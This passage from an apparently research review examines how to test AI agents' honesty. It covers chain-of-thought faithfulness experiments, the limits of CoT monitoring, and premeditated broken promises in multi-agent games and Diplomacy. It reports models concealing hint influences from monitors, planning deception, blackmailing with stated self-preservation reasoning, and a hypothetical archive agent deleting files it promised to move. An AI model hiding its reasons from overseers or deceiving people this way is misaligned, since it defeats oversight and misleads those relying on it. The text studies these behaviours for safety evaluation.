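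The layer being probed matters too. In *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026), a probe read a conversation partner's expertise best at layer 8, but changing the model's representation of it there had no effect on the output. Changes began to affect the output only near layer 36. The study covers one model and 28 base conversations, so the layer numbers probably won't generalise, but it shows that a probe can find information many layers before it affects the output.

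Information can also reach a model's final layer without determining its answer. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe on the final layer identified the right candidate in 74 percent of the trials where the model had picked the wrong one.

For sorting failures, a correct answer from the agent is better evidence of usable knowledge than a successful probe, because the model used the information to answer. But it doesn't show that the agent used the information when it acted. A more direct test is to replay the decision with the relevant fact written into the prompt. If the archive agent stops deleting originals once the prompt says that ten copies are missing, it probably lacked that fact or didn't use it. If it still deletes them, giving it more information won't help.

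Sobotka and colleagues ran a version of this test by writing the probe's reading of the hidden facts into the prompt. The models' choices changed considerably, but their payoffs did not consistently improve. At least in these games, the models still had trouble working out what to do with the information even when it was easier to use.

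## Testing whether the stated reasoning produced the action

The studies of stock ordering and poker used an agent's written reasoning as a guide to why it acted. This works only if the reasoning is *faithful*, meaning that it includes the main factors behind the action and that the action depended on it. A model may leave out the deciding factor, or justify a choice it would have made anyway, even if it doesn't intend to mislead.

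Agreement between reasoning and action doesn't prove that the reasoning produced the action, because the text may only report a choice already made. In Okcu and colleagues' grid world, the agent's preferred move typically settled about halfway through the reasoning, so the second half came too late to affect it. The first half may have affected the choice, since the preferred move changed six times on average before settling, but a reader can't tell from the text where it settled.

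Disagreement between the reasoning and the action doesn't prove unfaithfulness either, since the reasoning may have produced the decision and the agent then made a mistake in the command. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to change something and run the decision again.

### Adding an influence

In the simplest and weakest test, a tester adds something to the prompt that shouldn't matter, checks whether it changes the action, and then looks for it in the reasoning. In the archive job, the tester could add a colleague's remark that checking copies is a waste of time. If the agent then skips the check more often but never mentions the remark, its reasoning has left out a cause of the action.

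*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) traces the method to Turpin and colleagues, who showed in 2023 that models changed their answers when a supposed expert suggested one, but didn't mention the suggestion in their explanations. Anthropic applied the method to reasoning models in 2025, using six kinds of hint in multiple-choice questions. By Young's account, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in only 25 percent of the cases where it had changed the answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 percent. The unfaithful explanations were longer than the faithful ones, so a long explanation may still be unfaithful.

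Young repeated the test on 12 open models, with 498 questions and 41,832 runs. The rate at which models acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7 percent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's family and training predicted this rate better than its size did. The measured rate also depends on which text the tester reads. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) covers 10,506 cases in which a hint had influenced the answer. In 55.4 percent of them, the model acknowledged the hint only in its thinking text, which comes before the answer, and in 11.8 percent it didn't acknowledge the hint at all. A tester reading only the final answers would have counted about two thirds of the cases as unfaithful.

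These rates are rough, partly because they depend on what counts as an acknowledgement. Young found that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

Chance can also produce a false alarm. A model may switch to the hinted answer because it solved the problem on the second attempt, and it then has no hint to acknowledge. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, allow for this by running each case many times with and without the influence ("chain of thought", or CoT, is the usual name for written reasoning). If the action occurs at rate $p_1$ with the influence and $p_0$ without it, then at least this share of the actions owes something to the influence:

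$$R = \frac{p_1 - p_0}{p_1}$$

The score is the share of those actions whose reasoning uses the influence as a reason, divided by *R* and capped at 1. Suppose agents skip the check in 40 of 100 runs with the colleague's remark and in 30 of 100 without it. Then *R* is 10/40, or 0.25. If the reasoning gives the remark as a reason in 2 of the 40 runs, the score is 0.05/0.25 = 0.2. The score applies only to the set of runs. It can't show that the reasoning in a particular run omitted a real influence, because we can't tell which 10 of the 40 runs the remark changed.

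A low score may also mean only that the explanation was incomplete. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) raises this objection, arguing that any short text has to leave out most of a model's computation. The objection has some force for minor influences, but less for one that accounts for a quarter of the skipped checks. A high score can also mislead, because a model that lists everything in its prompt as a reason would get a perfect score.

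### Cutting, rewording and corrupting the reasoning

Changing the stated reasoning gives stronger evidence. If a tester cuts the text short and the action stays the same, the missing part wasn't needed. If a rewording that preserves the meaning changes the action, something other than the stated content mattered. If the tester inserts an error and the action reflects it, the action depends on the text. Lanham and colleagues tried all three on Claude models in 2023 and, as Young summarises, found that dependence on the stated reasoning varied substantially between tasks.

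Edits to the reasoning need care. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) prompts a model to reword the reasoning without losing any information or changing the order of the steps. To corrupt the reasoning, it prompts the model to act as "an evil mathematician" and supply one plausible but wrong next step.

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested when a model's written reasoning affects its answer. They took problems that the small open model Gemma-2-9B had solved, corrupted one step of its reasoning, deleted everything after that step and made the model continue. They measured how often the continuation ended in a wrong answer.

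| Problems | Accuracy without interference | Wrong answer after the corrupted step |
|---|---|---|
| Easy maths | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| Knowledge questions | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning | 57.9% | 40.9% |

The model seems to depend on its written reasoning mainly when the problem is hard for it. The three sets did not all receive the same kinds of error, but that difference doesn't explain this pattern. When Jia and Mu put numerical errors into the model's reasoning on hard arithmetic problems, 64.5 percent of them led to a wrong answer.

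Some of those wrong answers may not come from the inserted step. Human annotators reviewed a sample of hard problems in which, according to a keyword rule, the model had carried the error through. They judged that the model had ignored the step in 40 percent of these cases.

The right answers are even harder to interpret, because the model may have ignored the error, which means it wasn't using the text, or noticed and corrected it, which means it was. Jia and Mu had another model sort the right answers into these two groups, and the share it classed as ignoring the error ranged from 4.0 to 89.2 percent depending on how they worded its instructions.

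An agent that catches errors in its reasoning can look unfaithful to it. *Agentic Critical Training* (2026) gave an agent doing simulated household chores 400 pairs of actions, each with a plausible but wrong argument for one of the two. The original model followed the argument 81.75 percent of the time, compared with 28.25 percent after training in judging actions. The trained model had probably learned to reject bad arguments, although its reasoning would count as less faithful if judged only by how often it followed the argument it was given.

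Handwritten edits can also understate how much the reasoning matters, because the model may ignore a sentence it would never have written. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) compared such edits with *resampling*, in which the model rewrites its reasoning from a chosen point and the researchers select versions with the property they want. In scenarios where a model could blackmail someone or expose wrongdoing, inserting handwritten doubts or ethical concerns barely changed how often it did so. Resampled sentences with the same meaning had much larger effects, and in some cases eliminated the behaviour.

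Resampling also lets researchers test whether a reason the agent gives influenced its action. Some of the blackmailing models wrote that their own survival came first. Macar and colleagues regenerated the reasoning until that idea no longer appeared anywhere in it, and the decision to blackmail hardly changed. Removing sentences that planned the blackmail had a larger effect. In these four models, the sentences about self-preservation seem to have had little influence on the decision, although a reader would naturally have taken them as stating the motive.

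### Swapping in reasoning that points to another action

A swap replaces all of the agent's reasoning with reasoning that the same model wrote for a slightly different situation. The situation then favours one action and the reasoning another, so the agent's choice shows which has more influence. The transplants in Okcu and colleagues' grid world were swaps of this kind. Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, did the same with files and could check each action against a rule.

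The agent works in a small simulated file system, where it must archive every unlocked log file and never touch a locked one. A background program occasionally toggles a file's lock and reports which file changed, but not whether it is now locked. Two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, were tested as the agent.

The researchers made pairs of histories that differed only in whether one log file started out locked. The model wrote reasoning for each version, and they then inserted the reasoning from the unlocked version into the locked version. In a second set of pairs, the program switched the lock once before the decision, so the agent had to work out the current state. The table shows the number of pairs in which the agent moved the file.

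| | Qwen3-8B, lock unchanged | Qwen3.5-9B, lock unchanged | Qwen3-8B, lock switched | Qwen3.5-9B, lock switched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 114 | 104 | 122 | 303 |
| File unlocked, own reasoning | 45 | 41 | 37 | 12 |
| File locked, own reasoning | 0 | 0 | 4 | 7 |
| File locked, reasoning for the unlocked version | 43 | 41 | 39 | 12 |

When the locks were unchanged, both models with the same reasoning moved the locked file almost exactly as often as the unlocked one. They could still see from the history that the file was locked, but the reasoning had more influence on their actions. For Qwen3-8B, this was also true after a switch.

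Qwen3.5-9B's result after a switch is less informative because the model rarely moved the file, locked or unlocked, when it used its own reasoning. Swapping one text for the other could therefore change little. The reasoning may still have had an effect, since without any reasoning the model moved the locked file in 98 of the 303 pairs.

Mouseli and Moayedi replaced the reasoning with dots of the same length to test whether it helped only by giving the model more room to compute. With the dots, Qwen3-8B broke the lock rule in 47 percent of its attempts to move or delete a file, about as often as with no reasoning (49 percent). With its own reasoning, the rate was 6 percent. With an accurate table of every file's lock instead, the rate was 32 percent, so the reasoning did more than supply the facts.

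The reasoning written just before the action mattered most. In full runs, Qwen3-8B broke the rule in 22.8 percent of attempts without reasoning and 1.9 percent with it, even though the software deleted each turn's reasoning before the next turn. Keeping the earlier reasoning lowered the rate by another 0.5 points, which could be chance. In runs twice as long, keeping it lowered the rate from 4.6 to 1.7 percent. A tester should therefore start with the latest reasoning, but an earlier plan may also matter in a long job.

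A swap can still make reasoning look more faithful than it is. The transplanted text usually contains a conclusion about what to do, and the agent may follow that conclusion whatever reasons come before it. When Mouseli and Moayedi edited only the statements about the lock, the move changed in just one pair. So the experiment shows that the text controlled the action, but not that the stated reasons produced the conclusion. The model could have settled on a conclusion early and written the reasons to fit.

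### Whether unmentioned influences matter when the task needs long reasoning

Most hint tests use hints that a model can act on without writing out any reasoning. Emmons and colleagues argued in 2025 that this explains the poor results. A model can settle on an answer to an easy question before writing a justification, but it has to show its work on a question it can solve only in writing. If they are right, unmentioned influences matter much less on the long, difficult tasks where an agent could do the most harm.

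The best evidence for this view comes from METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025). METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, gave three large models maths problems they couldn't solve, along with clues to the answer. Some clues stated the answer, while others required a calculation. In 21,272 runs where the model couldn't use the clue without written reasoning, METR found three in which it plausibly neither showed the steps nor mentioned the clue. A second model, which saw the reasoning and the answer but not the clue, detected 99.3 percent of clue use across all types of clue. It raised false alarms in 3.8 percent of runs without a clue.

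However, METR used a relaxed standard for faithfulness. A model that works through the clue's arithmetic but claims to have seen the numbers in a dream would pass. Under a stricter standard that required models to acknowledge the clue, they were not reliably faithful even on complex clues. The relaxed standard makes sense for catching bad behaviour, but a false explanation like the dream would mislead someone who wants to know why an agent acted.

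In the 2026 post *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, Dhoot tested 11 models, including some much newer ones. All of them silently followed simple hints more often than they chose the same answer without a hint. The difference ranged from 3 to 38 percentage points and was largest for GPT-5.5. For hints that needed a calculation, it was at most 5 points. Dhoot points out that the models may have been unable to decode the complex hints, or less inclined to follow them, so the smaller difference doesn't show that they are generally open about their reasons.

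Bürger and colleagues found contrary evidence using medical diagnoses that a model could hardly ever get right without written reasoning. When Qwen3-8B chose among ten thyroid conditions, the patient's sex influenced at least 19 percent of its correct diagnoses, and an entry about thyroxine, a thyroid hormone, influenced at least 24 percent. The model's written reasoning almost never used either as a reason.

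The researchers tested whether the model could have added the patient's sex at the last moment, after the necessary reasoning was over, as a defender of the first view might argue. They inserted the detail only at the point where the answer had settled and left the earlier reasoning unchanged. This produced about 7 percent of the full effect for the patient's sex and 14 percent for the thyroxine entry, so most of the influence must have come from changing the reasoning along the way.

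Macar and colleagues found how a hint can influence reasoning that never mentions it. They pasted longer and longer parts of such reasoning under the same question with the hint removed. The share of answers matching the hint usually rose gradually, with no single sentence responsible. When the model saw the hint, it also wrote "Wait", a word that often introduces second thoughts, 30 percent less often. Each step can look reasonable while the hint affects which facts the model recalls and when it reconsiders.

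The two sides tested different kinds of influence. In METR's and Dhoot's harder tests, the model had to work out the clue in writing before it could use it. A patient's sex needs no working out and can bias the model's reasoning about something else. Whether an influence shows up in the reasoning seems to depend on whether the model needs written reasoning to act on it, and a long or difficult task doesn't guarantee that it does. In the archive job, a coded instruction to delete files would probably show up in the agent's reasoning, but an impatient tone in the owner's message might make the agent check fewer copies without showing up there at all.

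### From small models to the strongest

The swap experiment used models with 8 and 9 billion parameters, Jia and Mu used models with 7 to 9 billion, and Bürger and colleagues used models with up to 31 billion. The results are enough to refute the claim that written reasoning never affects what a model does, since it controlled what the file agents did. They also refute the claim that a model that needs to write out its reasoning will always reveal what influenced its answer. But they can't show how often reasoning controls actions or leaves out influences in the strongest models, which are much larger and were trained differently.

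A stronger model may depend on its written reasoning for fewer tasks than a weaker one, if models depend on it mainly when a task is hard for them. Dhoot found that most of the 11 models needed written reasoning to multiply multi-digit numbers, but Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the same trend in a more recent model. GPT-6 Astra can do far more without written reasoning than its predecessors, and when it does reason, it writes less, sometimes almost nothing. A monitor that saw only the prompt and the reasoning was generally worse at identifying what Astra had done, or what had influenced it, than it was with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In several tests, the difference mostly disappeared when OpenAI compared longer reasoning from both models, which suggests that much of the problem is that Astra writes less reasoning.

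That doesn't explain every case. In one test, OpenAI added a patient's opinion to a health question. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but even Astra's longer reasoning gave a rationale that seemed independent of the opinion. Astra's final answers did cite the opinion more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's, though. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, the 12 open models almost never acknowledged a hint in the answer without also acknowledging it in the thinking text. A tester who relies on the thinking text because of that result could miss acknowledgements that Astra makes only in its final answers.

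## Announcements the agent did not keep

An agent can fail to do what it announced even when its actions match its private reasoning. The archive agent promised the owner that it would move all forty files, but it deleted the ten largest, exactly as it had privately planned. Tests for unfaithful reasoning would not detect this, because they don't cover what the agent told the owner.

To find out whether an agent meant to break its announcement, a scorer also needs the private plan, recorded before the announcement.

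### Plan, announcement, action

Shi and colleagues recorded the plan, the announcement and the action in their repeated games. Each round had three stages:

1. Each agent privately writes which action it intends, what it will tell the others and how it will react to their announcements.
2. The agents announce their intended actions in turn, and each sees the announcements made before its own.
3. Each agent reads all the announcements and privately chooses its action.

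After each round, the agents saw everyone's actions and payoffs and rated their trust in each other from 1 to 5. These ratings went into the next round's planning prompt.

Comparing the stages gives four patterns, which the table illustrates with the Volunteer's Dilemma. In this game, five agents each decide whether to volunteer. If at least one does, volunteers get nothing and the others get $1 each. If nobody does, everyone loses $5. The last column shows how 1,000 decisions by GPT-5.2 split across the four patterns.

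| Pattern | Example | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Fully honest | Plans to volunteer, says so and does | 524 |
| Planned to deceive but kept the announcement | Plans not to volunteer, says it will and does | 184 |
| Unplanned break | Plans to volunteer, says so and does not | 279 |
| Planned break | Plans not to volunteer, says it will and does not | 13 |

The *premeditation rate* is the share of broken announcements that already differed from the private plan:

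$$PR = \frac{\text{cases where action} \neq \text{announcement and announcement} \neq \text{plan}}{\text{cases where action} \neq \text{announcement}}$$

For GPT-5.2 in this game, it is 13/(13 + 279), or 4.5 percent.

The formula is ambiguous in games with more than two options. An agent might plan to catch five fish, announce two and then catch three. The formula counts this as premeditated, but Shi and colleagues write that they exclude such cases because the plan did not predict the action.

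### Ten rounds of six games

The study tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick in six games, each played by five agents over ten rounds. It ran each of the 126 combinations of game and group 20 times, for a total of about 126,000 decisions. In 18 of the combinations, all five agents used the same model. The table gives the percentage of announcements that agents broke in those groups, with the premeditation rate in parentheses.

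| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma: diners split the bill equally and order a cheap or an expensive dish | 96.7 (99.9) | 26.7 (98) | 98.4 (99.8) |
| El Farol Bar: going out pays only if fewer than half go | 49.3 (32) | 36.6 (74) | 98.6 (100) |
| Tragedy of the Commons: a lake collapses if the agents catch too many fish | 74.2 (54) | 53.8 (89) | 10.1 (28) |
| Volunteer's Dilemma | 29.2 (4.5) | 61.9 (44) | 65.7 (87) |
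| Public Goods: contributions grow by half and everyone shares them | 25.5 (92) | 19.8 (92) | 87.6 (95) |
| Weakest Link: the lowest effort in the group sets everyone's reward | 15.3 (76) | 0 (none broken) | 25.0 (75) |

The game matters as much as the model. Llama has the widest range of any single model, from 10.1 to 98.6 percent. The paper's conclusion gives a range of 0 to 98.6 percent "for the same model", but the 0 comes from Claude.

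Agents had planned about 79 percent of these breaks overall, but fewer than half in four combinations of model and game. The share was lowest for GPT-5.2 in the Volunteer's Dilemma, which Shi and colleagues present as the only exception.

The prompts probably raised the premeditation rate. The first prompt asks for the intended action and the public message separately, which suggests that they might differ, and tells the agent to maximise its outcome. The last prompt shows the agent its private plan again just before it acts, which reminds it of any deception it planned. Running the last stage without this reminder would show how much it affects the rate.

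### Who loses when an agent breaks its word

In the Diner's Dilemma, everyone earns $3 if all order the cheap dish and $2 if all order the expensive one. But each diner can gain by ordering the expensive dish, because the others pay most of the extra cost.

GPT-5.2 and Llama agents broke nearly all their announcements in this game, but in opposite directions. The GPT-5.2 agents announced the cheap dish, ordered the expensive one and earned $2.00 each. The Llama agents announced the expensive dish, ordered the cheap one and earned $2.99 on average, close to the highest average the group could earn. Their broken announcements harmed nobody, but the Llama agents gave each other an average trust rating of only 1.07 out of 5. It is unclear why they announced the expensive dish.

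In other cases everyone loses. In the first round of the Volunteer's Dilemma, the Llama agents broke 98 percent of their announcements and earned −$5 on average. That average is possible only if no agent volunteered in any of the 20 games, so nearly all of the announcements must have been promises to volunteer.

The rate of broken announcements can also fall without agents becoming more cooperative. Claude broke every announcement in the first round of the Diner's Dilemma and 6 percent in the second, and the rate then stayed between 12 and 28 percent. But the payoffs show that its agents ordered the expensive dish almost every time throughout, and after the first round they mostly announced that they would. Similarly, GPT-5.2's rate in the Public Goods game fell from 97 to 5 percent while its payoff settled at about what agents earn if nobody contributes. But Claude's payoff in that game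 rose by about a fifth, so its agents became more cooperative as well as more honest.

Groups that mixed models had clearer winners and losers. In the Diner's Dilemma, a single Llama agent that announced first among four GPT-5.2 agents averaged $0.82 per round, while the others averaged $2.37. Among four Claude agents, it averaged $0.02 and the others $2.62. Shi and colleagues argue that this happens because Llama treats announcements as binding, while the other two models treat them as *cheap talk*, the economists' term for messages that cost nothing to send and don't bind the sender.

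The evidence for that explanation is weak. A lone Llama agent's order matched the majority's announcements in only 52 to 59 percent of cases, not much above the 50 percent expected by chance. In all-Llama groups, the agents usually did the opposite of what the others had announced. The payoff gap also reversed when two Llama agents played with three GPT-5.2 agents.

### Announcements that the researchers assigned

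*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a companion study, tested nine models in single rounds of the same six games. Each prompt included the announcement the model had supposedly made and the other players' announcements, then asked for the model's action. The models did not write their own announcements. On average, they departed from the announcement in 56.6 percent of cases, from 29.4 percent for Qwen3-30B to 68.2 percent for Gemini 3 Flash.

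The study sorts these departures into four classes by comparing the result with what would have happened if the agent had done what it announced, assuming everyone else does what they announced. The last column shows how often a model made each kind of departure when one was available.

| Class | Agent's payoff | Group's welfare | Opportunities taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win-win | Rises | Does not fall | 72.9% |
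| Selfish | Rises | Falls | 38.4% |
| Altruistic | Does not rise | Rises | 27.7% |
| Sabotaging | Does not rise | Does not rise | 19.3% |

The labels describe effects, not motives. For example, if an agent withdraws its offer to volunteer and nobody else has offered, the study calls this sabotage, even if the agent was hoping that someone else would step in.

Another model, GPT-5.1, read the explanations for 20,428 broken announcements and rated how aware the agent seemed to be of breaking its word. Adding up the published counts for all nine models gives these shares:

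| Level | What the explanation contains | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No mention of the announcement | 49.6% |
| 2 | Mentions the announcement but not the departure | 4.3% |
| 3 | Acknowledges the change in neutral words, such as "reconsidering" | 29.8% |
| 4 | Uses words such as "lie" or "break promise" | 4.7% |
| 5 | Reasons strategically, for example that nobody can see the choice | 11.5% |

Shi and colleagues conclude that most of the models usually break promises without stating any awareness of it. This is true only if level 3, which the scale calls "implicit awareness", counts as unaware. Levels 1 and 2 alone make up more than half of the cases for only four of the nine models. The prompt also asked for "brief reasoning", so not mentioning the announcement there is weak evidence that the model had overlooked it.

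At least one of these cases doesn't look like a lie. Qwen3-30B had supposedly announced that it would catch no fish. It argued for honouring this commitment and concluded that "0 is optimal", but its recorded action was to catch five fish. The model may have made a mistake, or the record may be wrong.

A more serious weakness is that the announcements were assigned to the models rather than chosen by them. A model might reasonably ignore an announcement it did not choose, and the scoring would make it look as if it lied habitually. A model that completely ignored its announcements would still match them by chance about half the time in the three games with two options and one time in six in the three games with six options, so it would appear to break 66.7 percent of them.

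GPT-5-mini departed from its announcements in 66.7 percent of cases overall. The rate was 50 percent in nearly every two-option game and 83 percent in every six-option game. When it explained these departures, 83 percent of its explanations never mentioned the announcement. The simplest explanation is that it treated the announcement as irrelevant. Most of the other models had lower departure rates, so they probably gave their announcements some weight.

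Shi and colleagues expected models that break assigned announcements to break their own too. The first round of the repeated games allows a rough check, because the agents wrote their own announcements and had no history with each other. The agents broke 70 percent of these announcements on average, so the prediction was right overall.

But whether an announcement is assigned seems to matter a lot in some games. In the Weakest Link game, Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke half of its assigned announcements, while Claude Opus 4.6 broke none of the announcements it wrote itself. An agent that writes its own announcement can announce what it already intends to do. These are different models, though, so a better test would have one model write its own announcements in half of the runs and use assigned ones in the other half.

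### Changing course after hearing the others

Some broken announcements are sensible responses to new information. In one example from the one-shot study, three agents share a lake that collapses if they catch more than nine fish in total. One agent has announced two fish, and the other two have announced four each. Those catches would total ten, leaving everyone with nothing. By catching one fish instead of two, the first agent saves the lake and everyone's catch. The study classifies this as a win-win lie, but most people would call it a reasonable revision.

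GPT-5.2's unplanned breaks in the Volunteer's Dilemma may have a similar cause. An agent that planned to volunteer and said so might hear the other two offer and decide that it isn't needed. This is reasonable for one agent, but if all three do it, nobody volunteers. GPT-5.2's average payoff of −$0.73 implies that nobody volunteered in between 15 and 26 percent of rounds, but it doesn't show how many of those failures came from withdrawn offers.

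The premeditation rate can't identify such revisions, because it uses only the intended action. The first prompt also includes a question about how the agent will react to the others. Suppose an agent writes that it will volunteer unless someone else offers. If it announces that it will volunteer, then stands down after someone else offers, it has followed its private plan, but the formula counts this as an unplanned break. A fairer score would treat the plan as a rule and apply it to the announcements the agent heard.

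*Playing Against the Machine* (2026) scored people's statements in roughly this way. Participants played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Some stated conditional rules, such as copying the partner's last move, and their next decision matched the rule in about 90 to 98 percent of cases. But when they had threatened to punish defection and the partner then defected, they carried out the threat only about half the time. Promises and threats therefore need separate scores, and a threat should count as broken only if its condition was met.

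AI agents also bluffed in *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues, 2026), where they competed for resources and declared their future attacks. They made false declarations even without permission to lie. Explicit permission mainly increased bluffing and diversion, and had less effect on backstabbing. An overall rate of false declarations would hide this difference, just as averaging absolute gaps in the simulated nuclear crises hides whether a model did more or less than it announced.

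A replay can help separate changes the agent made in response to others' announcements from promises it would have broken anyway. The researcher keeps the agent's plan and announcement, changes what the others announce and runs the final choice again. If the agent volunteers when nobody else offers but withdraws when someone does, it is reacting to the others. If it never volunteers, their announcements didn't cause it to break its promise.

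It would also help to let agents correct their announcements, which neither study by Shi and colleagues allowed. Researchers could then distinguish an agent that openly changed its plan from one that left the others relying on a statement it knew was out of date.

### Promises in Diplomacy

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players negotiate in private and then submit their moves at the same time. Unlike in the games above, players decide whether to promise anything, what to promise, and to whom.

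The best-known AI player, Meta's Cicero (2022), combines a language model with a planning program. For *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues ran 24 games between people and copies of Cicero. They recorded each player's intended moves before the negotiations, taking Cicero's from its logs and asking the people for theirs. Software then extracted the promised moves from the messages and compared them with the final orders.

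Cicero broke a commitment in 0.76 percent of its messages to people. People did so in 1.2 percent of their messages to Cicero and 1.5 percent of their messages to each other. However, people suspected that 14.4 percent of Cicero's messages were lies, twice the rate for messages from other people. Cicero may have broken few commitments because it wrote its messages to fit moves it had already planned, though it could still break a promise if it changed its plan later. The comparison of broken commitments is uncertain because only 51 percent of the breaks that the software flagged were real.

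The recorded intentions also show how often negotiation changed a plan. Wongkamjan and colleagues counted a player as persuaded if it made a move that another player had suggested and that was not in its original plan. People persuaded Cicero in 8.6 percent of their attempts and each other in 21.1 percent. A scorer who compared only the original plan with the final orders would count every such change as a departure from the plan.

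Later language models play Diplomacy without special training. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) tracked the promises of four models in eight games each. One copy of GPT-4o identified the promises, and another judged whether the next orders kept them. The models broke between 35.2 percent (Gemini 2.5 Flash) and 51.2 percent (Kimi K2) of their promises. These rates are not comparable with Cicero's, which are shares of all messages, including those without promises. They are also approximate, because GPT-4o's repeated judgements agreed only moderately.

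The models broke 60 to 78 percent of their promises to join an attack or support another player's unit, but only 10 to 49 percent of their promises not to attack or interfere. Duffy and colleagues suggest that models break the promises that would limit them most.

Execution errors could explain some of the broken promises. A player can keep a promise not to attack by doing nothing, but a promise of support requires a valid order for the right units. The game rejected 6 to 14 percent of the models' orders, and support orders were often invalid. If a second attempt also failed, the harness made the unit hold its position. A model that tried to help an ally but got the order wrong could look as if it had broken its promise deliberately. Such errors are unlikely to account for most of the broken promises, but a scorer should check for rejected orders before counting betrayals.

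Slips are also a poor explanation for the difference between Kimi and Gemini. The two broke promises to attack or support at similar rates, but Kimi broke promises not to attack or interfere nearly three times as often as Gemini did. A failed order is least likely to break that second kind of promise.

### Promises based on a false belief

An agent may also promise something it cannot do. For example, a chatbot that runs only when the user writes to it can't keep a promise to send a reminder tomorrow. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 293 requests of this kind. In 45.9 percent of their responses, four small open models with no tools and no information about these limits promised something impossible or claimed to have already done it. Telling them that they could not act between messages cut this rate nearly in half, which suggests that many of these promises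 were mistakes about their own abilities.

The rate for GPT-6.1 Sol was 4.4 percent, but the model also graded its own answers. Even when a suitable tool was available, every model sometimes made a promise without calling the tool. An impossible promise, unlike most broken announcements, can be caught as soon as the agent makes it, by comparing it with the agent's tools.

An agent can also misunderstand what it is announcing. *From Apology to Action* (2026) describes a game in which option B meant cooperation and option A meant defection. In one run, Claude proposed that both players choose B but then chose A, clearly breaking its announcement. In another, it described both players choosing A as cooperation. If it had promised to cooperate and then chosen A, it might have believed it was keeping its word.

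Agents seem to break stated commitments much less often when they have no payoff to maximise. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) asked three models whether they would comply with a policy and then put them under pressure to violate it. The models expressed strong commitment in every run but violated the policy in 2.9 to 6.2 percent of runs. Because the stated commitment was always strong, it could not be used to predict which runs would end in a violation.

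## Measuring spirals driven by an opponent's reactions

An agent can do what it said it would, read its situation correctly and issue the right commands, and still end up in a conflict it never planned. This happens when it and another party react to each other's actions, as when the two archive agents keep restoring and deleting the same files.

To measure a spiral, a researcher has to work out how much of the rise in conflict came from the opponent's reactions. Conflict could also rise because one side intended it from the start, or because the rules reward whichever side escalates most.

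### A model of two sides reacting

Between the world wars, the British scientist Lewis Fry Richardson described arms races with a pair of equations. In a simplified version, each side's next level of hostility is *a* times its own last level plus *k* times the other side's:

$$x_{t+1} = a\,x_t + k\,y_t \qquad\quad y_{t+1} = a\,y_t + k\,x_t$$

Here *a* is how much of a side's behaviour carries over to the next turn, and *k* is how strongly it reacts to the other side. Adding the two equations shows that the combined level is multiplied by *a* + *k* each turn.

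Suppose both sides are at zero when the first accidentally takes a step of 100. The table uses *a* = 0.5 and gives each side's level and the sum of the two.

| Turn | *k* = 0.3 | *k* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 + 0 = 100 | 100 + 0 = 100 |
| 1 | 50 + 30 = 80 | 50 + 60 = 110 |
| 2 | 34 + 30 = 64 | 61 + 60 = 121 |

With *k* = 0.3, the combined level falls by a fifth each turn, to about 11 after ten turns. With *k* = 0.6, it rises by a tenth each turn and reaches 259 over the same period.

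If the two sides react with different strengths, the long-run factor is *a* + √(*k*₁*k*₂). When an agent with *k* = 0.6 faces one with *k* = 0.3, the factor is 0.92, so the effect of the accident dies out. It therefore makes little sense to call an agent prone to spirals without specifying its opponent.

Richardson's equations also contained a constant for grievances and ambitions that don't depend on the other side. With a constant of 20 and *a* = 0.5, an agent whose opponent stays at zero levels off at 40. Two such agents that react to each other with *k* = 0.3 each level off at 100. The constant accounts for 40 of that and the reactions for the other 60, but an observer who saw only the final level couldn't separate the two.

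The model is crude. A real agent may ignore several provocations and then jump, and its *k* may change as trust wears away.

### The echo of one accidental defection

The repeated prisoner's dilemma is a cleaner example. A *tit-for-tat* player cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) recounts that this rule could beat far more elaborate ones in Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments of the late 1970s and early 1980s.

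Suppose two tit-for-tat players are cooperating when an accident turns the first player's move in round 5 into a defection. The second player copies it in round 6, the first copies that in round 7, and they take turns defecting for the rest of the game. With the usual payoffs (3 each when both cooperate, 5 for a lone defector and 0 for the other player), each player's average falls from 3 to 2.5 per round. In the reaction model, tit-for-tat has *a* = 0 and *k* = 1, so the retaliation neither fades nor grows. A second accident can end it or leave both players defecting permanently.

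A *generous* player sometimes cooperates after a defection. If both players forgive one defection in three, the echo has only a 13 percent chance of lasting beyond five rounds. A *contrite* player that has defected by accident accepts one retaliation without answering it, which ends the echo immediately. But contrition works only if the player knows that it defected. If the second player misread a cooperative move as a defection, the first would treat the retaliation as unprovoked. Generosity helps with both accidental defections and misread moves, though an opponent that defects on purpose can exploit it.

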